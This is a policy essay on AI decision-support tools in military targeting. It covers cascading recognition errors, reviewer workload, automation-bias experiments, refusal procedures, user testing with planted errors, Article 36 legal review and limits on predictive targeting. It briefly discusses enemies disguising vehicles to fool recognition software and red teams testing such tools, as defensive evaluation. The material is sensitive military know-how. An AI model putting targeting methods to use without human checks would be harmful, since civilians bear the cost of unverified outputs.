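Suppose another program looks for military depots, and marks a yard as one when the recognition tool has flagged at least two vehicles there. A bakery keeps 20 lorries in its yard. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 26% chance that it will flag at least two of the lorries and the bakery will appear on the map as a military depot. If the lorries are all the same model, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and the tool will probably either clear the whole fleet or flag most of it.

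A prioritisation tool then adds points to any vehicle that visits a place labelled as a depot, so the baker's lorry moves up the list. An analyst who looks up the lorry finds that one tool recognised it as military, another placed it at a depot and a third ranked it as important. All three results stem from one misread tarpaulin, although they look like separate findings.

Such cascading errors are even harder to catch when one system combines several steps. The user can then judge only whether to rely on the system, and the ICRC pointed out in its 2024 comments on Holland Michel's report that this judgement gets harder with every step the system takes over.

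Passing more information between tools would limit the damage from a wrong label. If the depot program received "15% likely to be military" instead of "military truck", it would give two flagged lorries much less weight. The software could also record the original observations behind each output, so that the analyst can see when three alerts come from one observation. An army could require a person to check the recognition tool's label before any other tool uses it, which takes time but catches the error where it is easiest to find.

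When an analyst rejects a label, the software should also recalculate everything that depended on it. Otherwise the map will still show the bakery as a depot after the lorry is gone from the list.

### Time to deliberate

The ICRC uses "human speed" to mean a pace at which people can still intervene. Tactical patience, an older idea, means delaying an action to gain time for observation and judgement. The ICRC's 2024 comments, citing US Army guidance from 2016, describe it as a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties.

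For the truck, tactical patience might mean circling a drone overhead for forty minutes while the driver unloads. If the crew sees him unload bread, they have their second source. A delay is far less useful if nobody observes anything new, so an order to slow down should specify what the crew should look for. The ICRC's 2025 recommendations do not specify at which points armed forces should slow down or set a minimum time.

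The time a user needs for checking depends on how many outputs arrive. A reviewer who receives 100 outputs in an eight-hour shift has 4.8 minutes for each, assuming no breaks, phone calls or difficult cases. If a proper cross-check takes 20 minutes, she can complete 24. The other 76 have to wait, go to a colleague or go through unchecked. If they wait and another 100 arrive the next day, the backlog grows to 152.

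She would have 49 seconds for each of the 585 vehicles on the recognition tool's list. Checking all of them at 20 minutes apiece would take 195 hours, or more than 24 shifts. An independent automatic source also helps here because it cuts the list to about 122 vehicles, but that gives her nearly four minutes for each, still far short of 20.

Armed forces may also use these tools to manage with fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an account of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps using the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The comparison is rough because many of the 2,000 were support staff rather than reviewers, but if the number of targets is the same, each of the 20 is responsible for about a hundred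 times as many.

A system can enforce a human pace by withholding the next output until the reviewer has finished the last, or by refusing an approval that comes too soon. A minimum time is easy to defeat, since a reviewer can wait it out without checking the output. A limit on the number of outputs per reviewer is probably better because it removes the reason to hurry, and commanders who want more targets then have to find more reviewers.

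### How readily people follow wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a user to act on a wrong output, or to overlook something because the software failed to flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of both mistakes from aviation and monitoring tasks, and finds automation bias in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. In targeting, a user might attack a civilian lorry that the software marked as military, or miss a school because the civilian-harm tool showed no warning. The military experiments so far have mostly tested whether people act on wrong advice.

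Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and whether the advice was right.

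People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at its peak for people in between, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

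Switching was sometimes the right choice, however, because a participant who had misidentified the aircraft should have switched after receiving correct advice. The curve therefore shows who follows AI advice, but little about who follows it when they shouldn't. Skill at the task also mattered. People who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. An analyst who can recognise a truck unaided is probably better able to reject a wrong label.

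In 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the rounds, including those where the advice was right.

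Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they knew the adviser had been extensively tested as when they knew testing was still under way. This difference hardly affected the civilians.

The gap between cadets and civilians may partly reflect how the data were collected. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, close to chance, compared with 77% for the cadets. Some civilians may not have understood the task or tried very hard, and statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for that. Their answers also date from 2022, when far fewer people had used AI tools.

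Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44–45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust, because they counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer. They seem to have included cadets who already had the right answer and kept it, since the 516 cadet rounds they analysed are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of 9 conditions ≈ 524). They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own judgement.

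*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which people deferred to a robot much more often. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

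In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when a robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In an online version with 423 people, the reversal rate was 67.3% and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants reversed their decisions about whether to kill at similar rates, although the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

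These rates differ from the cadets' 8.3% partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed, but the tasks probably explain more of the difference. The cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, whereas the drone participants had only their memory of a briefly shown picture, and nobody told them afterwards whether the robot had been right. Deferring to another observer is fairly reasonable in that position. In the laboratory, participants who kept their first answer had been more confident in it (about 66 on a scale of 100, against 49 for those who changed it). The drone experiment is therefore most useful for showing how users behave when they are allowed to reject an output but have no evidence on which to do so.

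Advice can shift moral judgements as well. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser for three months of a course. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing civilians to save all the soldiers led to the fewest deaths, about 4 million, while saving all the civilians led to about 6 million.

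After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48% of the cadets changed their answers. The share was nearly the same for the robot adviser (20 of 41 cadets) and the human one (10 of 21). The adviser then argued for protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers did so again. Sixteen returned to their original answers.

Every group received advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. The result is still uncomfortable for anyone who expects a commander's sense of proportionality to withstand a recommendation. Tossell and colleagues want systems to present the competing values together, which seems wise because the cadets' answers depended so much on which argument they had heard last.

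### From students and online workers to armed forces

In their 2023 paper, Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public as participants. They argued that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect these personnel to differ from anyone else at the task. The later West Point results suggest that they do differ.

Research outside the military supports the same conclusion. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. When specialists did work that matched their real jobs, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. Studies of civilians therefore probably exaggerate how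 often trained analysts follow wrong advice they can check.

The West Point participants, though, were cadets rather than serving officers. They completed a survey, typically in 12 minutes, for a very small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They answered without the pressure of enemy fire or a commander waiting for a list of targets, and the ICRC considers automation bias particularly pronounced under high pressure.

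Long use of a reliable system may also make users less cautious. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. A short survey cannot reproduce the experience of an operator whose tool has been right for six months, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often soldiers will approve wrong outputs, though they are more informative about which designs make approval too easy.

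### Making it possible to refuse

In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people on their own side in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A formal right to overrule a system is of little use if a unit routinely lets the system run.

The ICRC wants users to keep the "operational capacity to disregard outputs". It leaves the procedure to armed forces, which would have to decide what happens to an attack while people disagree about it. The safest rule is that the attack stops if the user rejects the output or does not respond. If the system instead proceeds unless someone objects within thirty seconds, a user who is not looking at the screen cannot stop it. A more senior officer might still overrule the user, but only after examining the evidence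 and recording a name and a reason.

Requiring written reasons can backfire if only users who reject an output have to give them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong figures. Bonus payments for good performance had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

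A targeting form should therefore make approval at least as much work as refusal. To approve the truck as a target, the analyst might have to name the independent source, enter the time of its last observation and list any contrary evidence. She could refuse by pressing one button and explain later. Specific fields are better than a free-text box, where analysts may just write "confirmed".

Records also show when reviewers are rubber-stamping outputs. Suppose an army knows from samples that about 59 of every 100 outputs are right, and a reviewer approves 97 of every 100. She must have approved at least 38 wrong ones. Supervisors could also test reviewers by adding known errors to the queue, much as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. In targeting, they would need to be very sure that a planted error could never reach a weapon.

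The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors, which is a reason for recording who made each decision. The effect depends on what people have to account for. If officers are questioned about every target they missed but never about the lorries they hit by mistake, signing their names will make them approve more targets.

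Second reviewers, like second sources, are useful if they are independent of the first. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs. If they work separately, the second catches 60% of what the first missed, and together they catch 84%. If the second sees the first's signature and looks less hard, she might catch only 10% of the remainder, for a total of 64%. She should therefore see the evidence before she learns what her colleague decided. Reviewing every output twice without adding staff would also cut the time per review from 4.8 minutes to 2.4, so it may make sense to reserve second reviews for attacks near civilians and for predictions about people.

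Another remedy is to make users think before they see the output. Holbrook and colleagues cite research on planning healthy meals, in which designs that prompted people to reason analytically reduced their overreliance on AI. They suggest requiring users to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. But participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also gave their own answer first, and many still changed it when the AI disagreed. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so it is unclear how much deciding first helped. A recorded first judgement does at least let a supervisor ask why the analyst changed her mind.

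Rejecting a correct output can also be fatal. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Accounts of what the system displayed vary, but its recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

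A good procedure would let one person reject a proposal to attack but require two people to dismiss a warning that civilians are present. When a user rejects an attack, the target survives for now and someone can look again, but people may die within minutes if a warning about civilians is dismissed.

### When delay costs lives

Officers will object that there isn't time to cross-check the output before the truck moves or fires. If the truck carries rockets that will hit a town in ten minutes, a twenty-minute cross-check protects the people near the truck but leaves the town exposed. Waiting can also cause a strike on the truck to kill more civilians, if the truck drives from an empty road into a crowded market.

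The law makes some allowance for this, because it requires only feasible precautions. An air-defence crew with seconds to act may have just a second radar to check against. But the urgency has to come from what the target is about to do. Software that finds targets faster than staff can check them creates a queue that feels urgent to staff even when no target in it is about to move or fire.

Much of the time pressure is also avoidable. In the experiment mentioned earlier, software cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. An army with that software could spend an extra hour on checking and still finish 14 hours and 40 minutes sooner.

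The vehicle example gives a rough idea of how many military targets a check gives up and how many civilian vehicles it spares. In the district where 1% of vehicles are military, checking the army's list against the independent second source removes 18 of the 90 military vehicles and about 445 of the 495 civilian ones, or one military vehicle for every 25 civilian ones. Near the front, where half the traffic is military, the same check would remove 900 military vehicles and 225 civilian ones, or four military vehicles for every civilian one.

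A commander cannot lawfully use that ratio to decide whether to check a target, because the duty to verify applies to each one. The ratio does show that limited checking time does the most good where real targets are rare. Skipping the check there would also bring little military advantage, because most of the missiles would hit civilian vehicles.

The objection is stronger when both sides use AI. An army that insists on checking may lose engagements to one that doesn't. We can't estimate how many from the automation-bias experiments, because waiting didn't put participants at a tactical disadvantage. The ICRC answers that speed also increases the risk of miscalculation and escalation. It adds that, at the strategic level, how users respond to a machine's analysis may determine whether a conflict escalates or never starts. This is a good argument for patience in a crisis, but it will not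 persuade a battery commander under fire.

Armed forces can settle many of the hard cases in advance by listing the threats that justify a quick approval, the minimum check that still applies to each, and the officer who reviews the decision afterwards. An incoming missile justifies a quick approval, but a program's ranking of a man as a probable fighter because of his phone records does not. He will usually still be there the next day, and by then someone may have found that his job repairing generators explains the records.

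## Testing, legal review, training and review after use

An army has to test an AI tool together with the analysts who will use it to learn whether they would catch an error such as a wrongly labelled truck. It can't learn this from an accuracy figure for the software alone, or by writing good rules for rejecting outputs. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, argue that measures against the risks of decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard inaccurate outputs.

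### Data that represent civilians

The ICRC wants datasets to be reliable, ethically sourced and representative of the place where the tool will operate, including where civilians are, how they move and what infrastructure they use. A recognition tool needs civilian examples because it learns what a military truck looks like partly from vehicles that aren't military. If its civilian examples are all cars and city buses, a farm truck with a canvas cover will look more like the military examples than the civilian ones.

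An average error rate can hide this weakness. If 90% of the civilian vehicles in a district are cars and 10% are farm lorries, a tool that wrongly flags 2% of the cars and 32% of the lorries has an overall false-alarm rate of 5% (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32). Nearly two thirds of its false detections are lorries, so farmers bear most of the risk. Testers will notice this only if they count errors separately for each type of vehicle.

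Similar errors can affect groups of people. The ICRC asks for measures against gender, racial, ethnic and disability bias, including advisers from varied backgrounds and, where feasible, data broken down by sex, age and disability. For instance, a tool that flags people who ignore a warning would single out deaf people, and its developers would probably never find out if their test data included no deaf people.

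Deleting a sensitive detail such as sex or ethnicity from the data often doesn't help, because phone use or travel patterns can reveal it. More data won't correct bad labels either. If earlier analysts labeled most men of fighting age near a battle as fighters, a model trained on their records will repeat the assumption.

Collecting data about civilians also means watching them, and an army that gathers records to protect civilians could use those records to choose whom to detain. The term "ethically sourced" gives developers little guidance on how much surveillance is acceptable. Counts of people on a street at different hours, without names or phone numbers, may be enough to estimate civilian harm.

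### Civilians and deception in tests

The ICRC asks developers to test tools in simulations of armed conflict that include an enemy's likely deceptions and realistic civilian activity and reactions. An empty firing range has neither, so organisers could add parked lorries, an ambulance and role players who behave as frightened people do, for example by turning their cars round at a roadblock. Testers could then discover that a tool classifies sudden U-turns as hostile before it is used in a town.

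Deception can make a system miss a military target or mistake a civilian object for one. An enemy might paint a military truck to look like a bakery van, for example. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which someone alters a school bus so that a system takes it for a military transport vehicle. Buchan also warns that attackers could hack into a system during development or use and reprogram it.

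Testers can use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to fool the tool. If the team succeeds, the army knows the tool can be fooled, but a failure shows only that this team couldn't do it with the time and knowledge it had. Analysts should take part in these trials, because a disguise that fools the software may be obvious to a person.

Simulations and formal methods are common substitutes for field trials, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) notes that they can assess AI systems only partially. A simulation includes only the civilian behaviour its programmers thought of. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a program meets a specification. They could prove that a screen always displays a warning when a reading is more than an hour old, but nobody can specify "civilian" precisely enough to prove that a tool recognises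 one.

### Planting errors for users to find

A direct way to test whether users can challenge a tool is to plant known errors among its outputs and count how many errors the users reject. The army needs cases where the correct answer is known, and an exercise can supply them because the organisers know what every vehicle is. In a hypothetical test, the organisers prepare 200 outputs and make 40 of them wrong, basing the errors on mistakes the tool has made. Analysts work through the outputs at their normal pace, with their usual screen and other sources, without knowing how many are wrong.

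The planted errors should differ in what they demand of the user:

| Planted error | What the user has to do to catch it |
|---|---|
| A farm lorry labelled "military truck" | Open the camera frame and compare it with the label |
| A correct label with yesterday's location | Notice the age of the reading |
| A military ambulance proposed as a target | Recognise a legal protection that the software did not assess |
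| A school missing from a civilian-harm estimate | Check a map although no warning has appeared |

If the analysts reject 28 of the 40 wrong outputs (70%) and 16 of the 160 right ones (10%), they approve 156 outputs, of which 12 (about 8%) are wrong.

The army also needs comparison groups. Some analysts could judge the same cases with only the label, and others without the tool. If the group with only the label also catches 28 errors, the source links and explanations on the full screen are probably not helping. If people without the tool make fewer mistakes than people with it, the tool is making decisions worse, even if it is accurate by itself.

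Forty errors are too few to measure the analysts' catch rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Even if they caught all 40, they might miss up to 7% of such errors in the long run. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

The proportion of wrong approvals also depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the district described earlier, 495 of the 585 vehicles on the software's list were civilian. If analysts rejected vehicles at the same rates as before, they would approve 81 of the 90 military vehicles and about 149 of the civilian ones, so about 65% of their approvals would be wrong. The rejection rates may also change with the tool's accuracy. People who search images for weapons tend to miss more of them when weapons are rare, and analysts may become less watchful if their tool is usually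 right.

If analysts catch the errors planted in a test, the result shows that they can catch those kinds of error with that screen and at that pace. It does not show whether they would catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and testers cannot mark judgements of proportionality against an answer key. People also check more carefully when they know they are being tested. A bad result is therefore more conclusive than a good one, because analysts who miss errors in a calm exercise are unlikely to do better in combat.

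There is no agreed measure of whether a user understands a tool. Besides counting the errors users reject, testers could ask them to predict the tool's output for a new image or to list its weaknesses. These measures may give different results, since an analyst who can describe the software perfectly may still approve its mistakes, and one who doesn't understand it may catch them because she knows trucks. The ICRC asks for "sufficiently predictable and reliable" outputs but gives no figure, so an army has to decide for itself whether a score of 70% is enough, preferably before it sees the results.

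Armed forces seem to have published little about how well users catch errors made by the targeting tools they use. The survey of West Point cadets comes closest, but it didn't involve a real targeting tool. The United States has a public channel for military test results. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) summarises a year of tests by the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Such a report could include the number of planted errors users caught without revealing what the errors were.

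### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method", so lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support tools.

Legal review is easiest to apply to software that forms part of a weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, include a targeting sensor when they review the missile system that contains it. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that connect decision-support software to fire-control systems so that the AI can cue a weapon automatically. Lawyers could treat software connected this way as an integral part of the weapon system.

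A recognition tool on an analyst's computer is harder to classify. Buchan would call it a means of warfare, which he defines as equipment, other than weapons, that directly affects a force's offensive capability. He thinks states must review software that identifies targets but not software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Israel has used Lavender and Gospel in Gaza to identify people and buildings as possible targets. Buchan counts both as means of warfare even though people make the final decisions.

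The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a separate recognition tool could fall outside its policy. A government could also argue that the tool's effect on offensive capability is indirect because a person has to act on the output. That argument is weak if the person approves nearly everything. Buchan's distinction can also be unclear, because an army can feed a terrain map into the program that selects targets.

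The ICRC says states "must" review AI decision support systems that form part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. For all other tools involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it says states "should consider" a review, at least as good practice. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, recommends a functional approach, in which reviewers look at what a tool does, identify the rules that govern those functions and check whether users can comply. This seems the most sensible approach, since software that produces a wrong label is just as dangerous whether or not lawyers call it a means of warfare.

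Reviewers will rarely find a decision-support tool unlawful in all circumstances, because a careful commander can always disregard it, so they are most useful when they set conditions on its use. If technical experts can't convince reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan suggests limiting it to defence or to stable environments, or requiring direct human control at all times. For the truck-recognition tool, reviewers might require a second source for every target and forbid its use in towns behind the lines.

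The ICRC also wants reviewers to consider how users behave, including their automation bias, so the results of a test with planted errors would be highly relevant. Buchan warns that a good test record for the software, without a technical explanation, "may be more luck than judgement". Large and varied tests make luck a less likely explanation, but reviewers still wouldn't know which change in conditions would cause the tool to fail.

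Many states may not conduct reviews. More than 170 are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that outsiders know of fewer than 20 countries that review new weapons. Some states may do so secretly, though probably not enough to account for the difference. The United States and Israel, which are not parties, also conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

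Buchan derives a narrower duty from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. In his view, states must therefore review a weapon, means or method before using it. Unlike Article 36, this duty doesn't require reviews during research and development or cover international law outside IHL.

States usually keep their reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers saw tests with users or only a supplier's accuracy figure. The reviewers may also lack information. The Lieber Institute article explains that companies can hold much of the performance data, and that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent states from obtaining it. A state can demand access in the purchase contract, when it still has some bargaining power. It can also publish its procedure while keeping the results secret, as Australia has done with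 a guide to its legal reviews.

### Updates and new uses

The ICRC wants developers to re-test a tool, and states to update its legal review, whenever its use changes or a modification alters its function or effects. Buchan similarly argues that only material changes require a new review. He writes that a state doesn't need one after making a drone lighter to save fuel, but does after modifying software that defends its own networks so that the software can attack an enemy's. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which Buchan considers more than Article 36 requires.

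A retrained recognition model falls somewhere between Buchan's two examples because its purpose stays the same but it may make different mistakes. If the old version misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test vehicles and the new one misclassifies 40, including 25 that the old version classified correctly, the update has removed 35 errors and introduced 25 new ones. Analysts who had learned to distrust the tool under trees may now face errors on open roads, where they trust it. Engineers can find the new errors by comparing the two versions' results for each vehicle instead of their totals.

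That comparison might take a night, but repeating the test with users takes analysts away from their work for days. The US Department of Defense (2025), in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, acknowledges that rapid changes make it harder to generalise from individual tests. It wants testers involved from the start of development. Early involvement helps, but if a supplier updates the software every week and a user test takes two weeks, analysts will always be working with a version that nobody has fully tested.

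An army could group routine changes into occasional releases and allow urgent updates only for serious faults. It would then have time to repeat the user test before each release, but an enemy who discovers a weakness could exploit it until the next release.

New uses need new tests even if the code stays the same. A day-old location may be good enough for planning a fuel delivery but useless for attacking a truck. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands use the Maven Smart System, and that the Pentagon is finding more uses for it in logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A single system is easier to learn, but users may lose independent sources for checking its outputs.

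### Training users

Under the ICRC's twelfth recommendation, every user should learn how the system produces its outputs, what its limitations are and how an enemy might exploit them. Training should also teach users to recognise automation bias. Armed forces should repeat the training in realistic exercises.

In the nine-country aircraft experiment, people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice most often, so a short introduction to AI might not be enough. Participants had their knowledge of AI before the experiment began, so the experiment doesn't show what a course would do. The result is still a reason to test users after training instead of assuming that any training helps.

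Exercises with planted errors can train analysts if instructors show them afterwards what they missed. An analyst who approved an outdated location will probably remember to check the timestamp better than one who only heard a lecture about it. Analysts also need practice without the tool to stay good at recognising vehicles themselves. When an update fixes a weakness, instructors should replace the examples of it.

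### Review after use and the power to suspend

Even thorough testing before a war can become outdated soon after the fighting starts because, as the ICRC points out, each side keeps changing its tactics to surprise the other. Two Dutch ministers give a similar warning at the start of *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI. They write that AI's ability to recognise patterns can become a vulnerability when its training data don't match the situation on the ground.

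The ICRC asks users to examine how reliable the outputs were in context, how people responded to them and what effect the tool had on civilians. This requires a record of what the tool showed, which version produced it, what other evidence the user saw and when the user decided. Reviewers should also sample outputs that users rejected, because if they examine only completed attacks, they will not learn how often users dismissed a correct warning about civilians.

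Reviewers often can't establish what an army hit. If an army attacks 200 vehicles, can investigate 80 and finds that 4 were civilian, it might report an error rate of 5%. But the true rate could be anywhere from 2%, if the other 120 were all military, to 62%, if they were all civilian. Neither extreme is likely, but the 5% figure is reliable only if the 80 resemble the rest. They may not, because investigators can reach some places more easily than others. Reports from residents, hospitals and aid organisations can help fill the gaps.

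When a review finds a problem with reliability, safety or legal compliance, the ICRC wants armed forces to be able to suspend the tool until they have modified, re-tested and re-reviewed it. The ICRC doesn't say who should have this power. A commander who depends on the tool for targets has a strong reason to keep it running, so the decision should probably rest with someone outside that chain of command. An army can also agree in advance on what would trigger a suspension, such as investigators finding a certain number of civilian vehicles among the last 50 approved targets they checked.

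An army can suspend part of a system. If the recognition tool starts to confuse farm lorries with military trucks during the harvest, the army could disable the military truck label in farming areas or return to an earlier version. Shutting down the whole system is much harder if the army has already reduced its staff. A targeting cell of 20 people that depends on Maven could not keep up its pace without the software, so the army would have to accept far fewer attacks until the tool was fixed. A commander who has not planned for that will be reluctant to switch the tool off.

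## Limiting the tasks and situations in which AI is used

An army that depends on a tool will find it hard to give up. The ICRC therefore advises users, in the ninth of its sixteen recommendations, to decide whether to use a system at all before they work out how. That decision depends on the task as much as on the software. A program that recognises trucks may be good enough to estimate traffic on a road, where a few mistakes hardly change the total, but far too unreliable to propose which truck to attack.

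### Deciding whether a tool suits the task

The ICRC wants users to check that a system suits the specific task and context, and has a clear goal and access to good data. "Find the shortest route for this convoy that avoids weak bridges" is a clear goal, and an engineer's survey supplies the data. "Find people who threaten our troops" is unclear because someone first has to decide what counts as a threat. That decision is built into the labels on the training data, where users are unlikely to examine it.

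An army should probably also ask whether it would find out if an output was wrong, and whether it could do the job as well without AI. For example, a patrol or a phone call to the town hall may tell a commander whether a yard belongs to a bakery sooner than any model could.

To comply, an army could require a short signed assessment that names the task, the alternative and the consequences of a mistake. People outside the office that wants to buy the system should do the assessment before the army signs a contract. The ICRC opposes a few uses however good the software is, and its clearest example is nuclear command and control.

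### Staying within tested conditions

The ICRC also asks armed forces to use each system only for tasks and in contexts for which they have specifically and rigorously tested and reviewed it. If they have tested a tank recogniser only in clear daylight, they should switch it off at night. An infrared camera shows a tank as a hot engine and warm tracks, which look very different from the daylight pictures the software was trained on. An ordinary classifier still returns a label and a score for every image, so users may see no sign that anything is wrong.

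Civilian engineers already work with similar limits. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that industry standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict operational constraints.

A written order can state the limit, but a software lock is harder to ignore. The program could check the light level and its location, and hide the label when either is outside the tested range. Like an on-screen warning, the lock works only for conditions the equipment can measure, so it wouldn't respond if the enemy started parking tanks under market awnings.

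Deciding which conditions count as tested is also hard. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, five types of terrain and four seasons make 240 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% takes roughly 300 correct results, so doing this for every combination would take at least 72,000 test images. In practice, testers will cover only some combinations, and someone will have to judge whether fog at dusk is close enough to fog at noon to count as tested. That person should decide before the operation rather than when a possible tank appears on the screen.

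Officers may object that the enemy will move at night. It probably will, and the army will then have to rely on the methods it used before it had the recogniser. The army can still run the recogniser at night without showing anyone the labels, and later compare them with what analysts established by other means. If the labels are accurate enough, it can extend the permission to night use.

General-purpose language models are hard to limit to particular tasks because their developers didn't build them for just one. An analyst can ask the same model to translate an intercepted message and then to judge whether the sender is a commander. Good test results in translation don't show that the model can make that judgment. An army could restrict analysts to a menu of tested tasks, but it would lose much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

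### Recommendations with hidden trade-offs

Zhou and Greipl call for particular caution when software recommends actions, partly because a recommendation can contain a value judgement that the user never sees.

Suppose a program has to recommend one of two bombs for destroying the truck in the yard. The larger bomb has a 95% chance of destroying the truck and would kill two civilians on average. The smaller one has an 85% chance and would kill an average of 0.5. The program scores each bomb by taking its percentage chance of success and subtracting a penalty for each expected civilian death. If the penalty is 5 points, the larger bomb scores 85 and the smaller 82.5, so the program recommends the larger. If the penalty is 10 points, the scores are 75 and 80, and it recommends the smaller.

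No treaty contains such a penalty. An engineer who sets it at 5 has made part of the proportionality judgement for every commander who later uses the program. The program could instead show the figures for both bombs and for waiting, and leave the commander to choose without a recommendation.

Some predictions need less caution than others. If a system predicts that a convoy will reach a bridge by noon, an observer can check at noon whether it has. A forecast that families will return to a village after curfew should only make an attacker more careful. The hardest legal problems arise when forces target a person because of a prediction.

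### Attacking a person because of a prediction

Zhou and Greipl write that, depending on the training data, it may be questionable whether armed forces can lawfully use predictions when deciding on the use of force. They don't develop the argument, but the rules on distinction suggest what it might be.

Before attacking a civilian, the attacker needs to know whether that person is currently taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft may look the same whatever his motive, but he remains protected if he steals them for personal gain. If he steals them to help the other side in the conflict, he is taking a direct part and may be attacked while he does so.

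A model trained on other people's records can estimate how many people with similar records turned out to be fighters, but it cannot establish why this man took the weapons. A forecast that he will join an attack next month is even weaker grounds for attacking him, because the law doesn't let an army kill a civilian for something he will probably do. Preparing a specific attack can already count as direct participation in hostilities, but then the army needs evidence of the preparation.

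The argument is weaker when the target belongs to the enemy's armed forces, whose members are generally lawful targets even when they are not fighting. Here a pattern can be evidence that a man is already a soldier. With armed groups that wear no uniform, lawyers disagree about who counts as a member, and the analysts who label the training data may decide the question without openly addressing it. If they label a group's accountants and preachers as fighters, the model will flag similar people too, although neither job amounts to fighting.

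An intelligence officer could reply that analysts have always relied on patterns. When they see men digging beside a road at night, they suspect a mine because other men who did this were laying mines. Nobody can observe intent directly, and most of what an army knows about its enemy comes from the past behaviour of other people.

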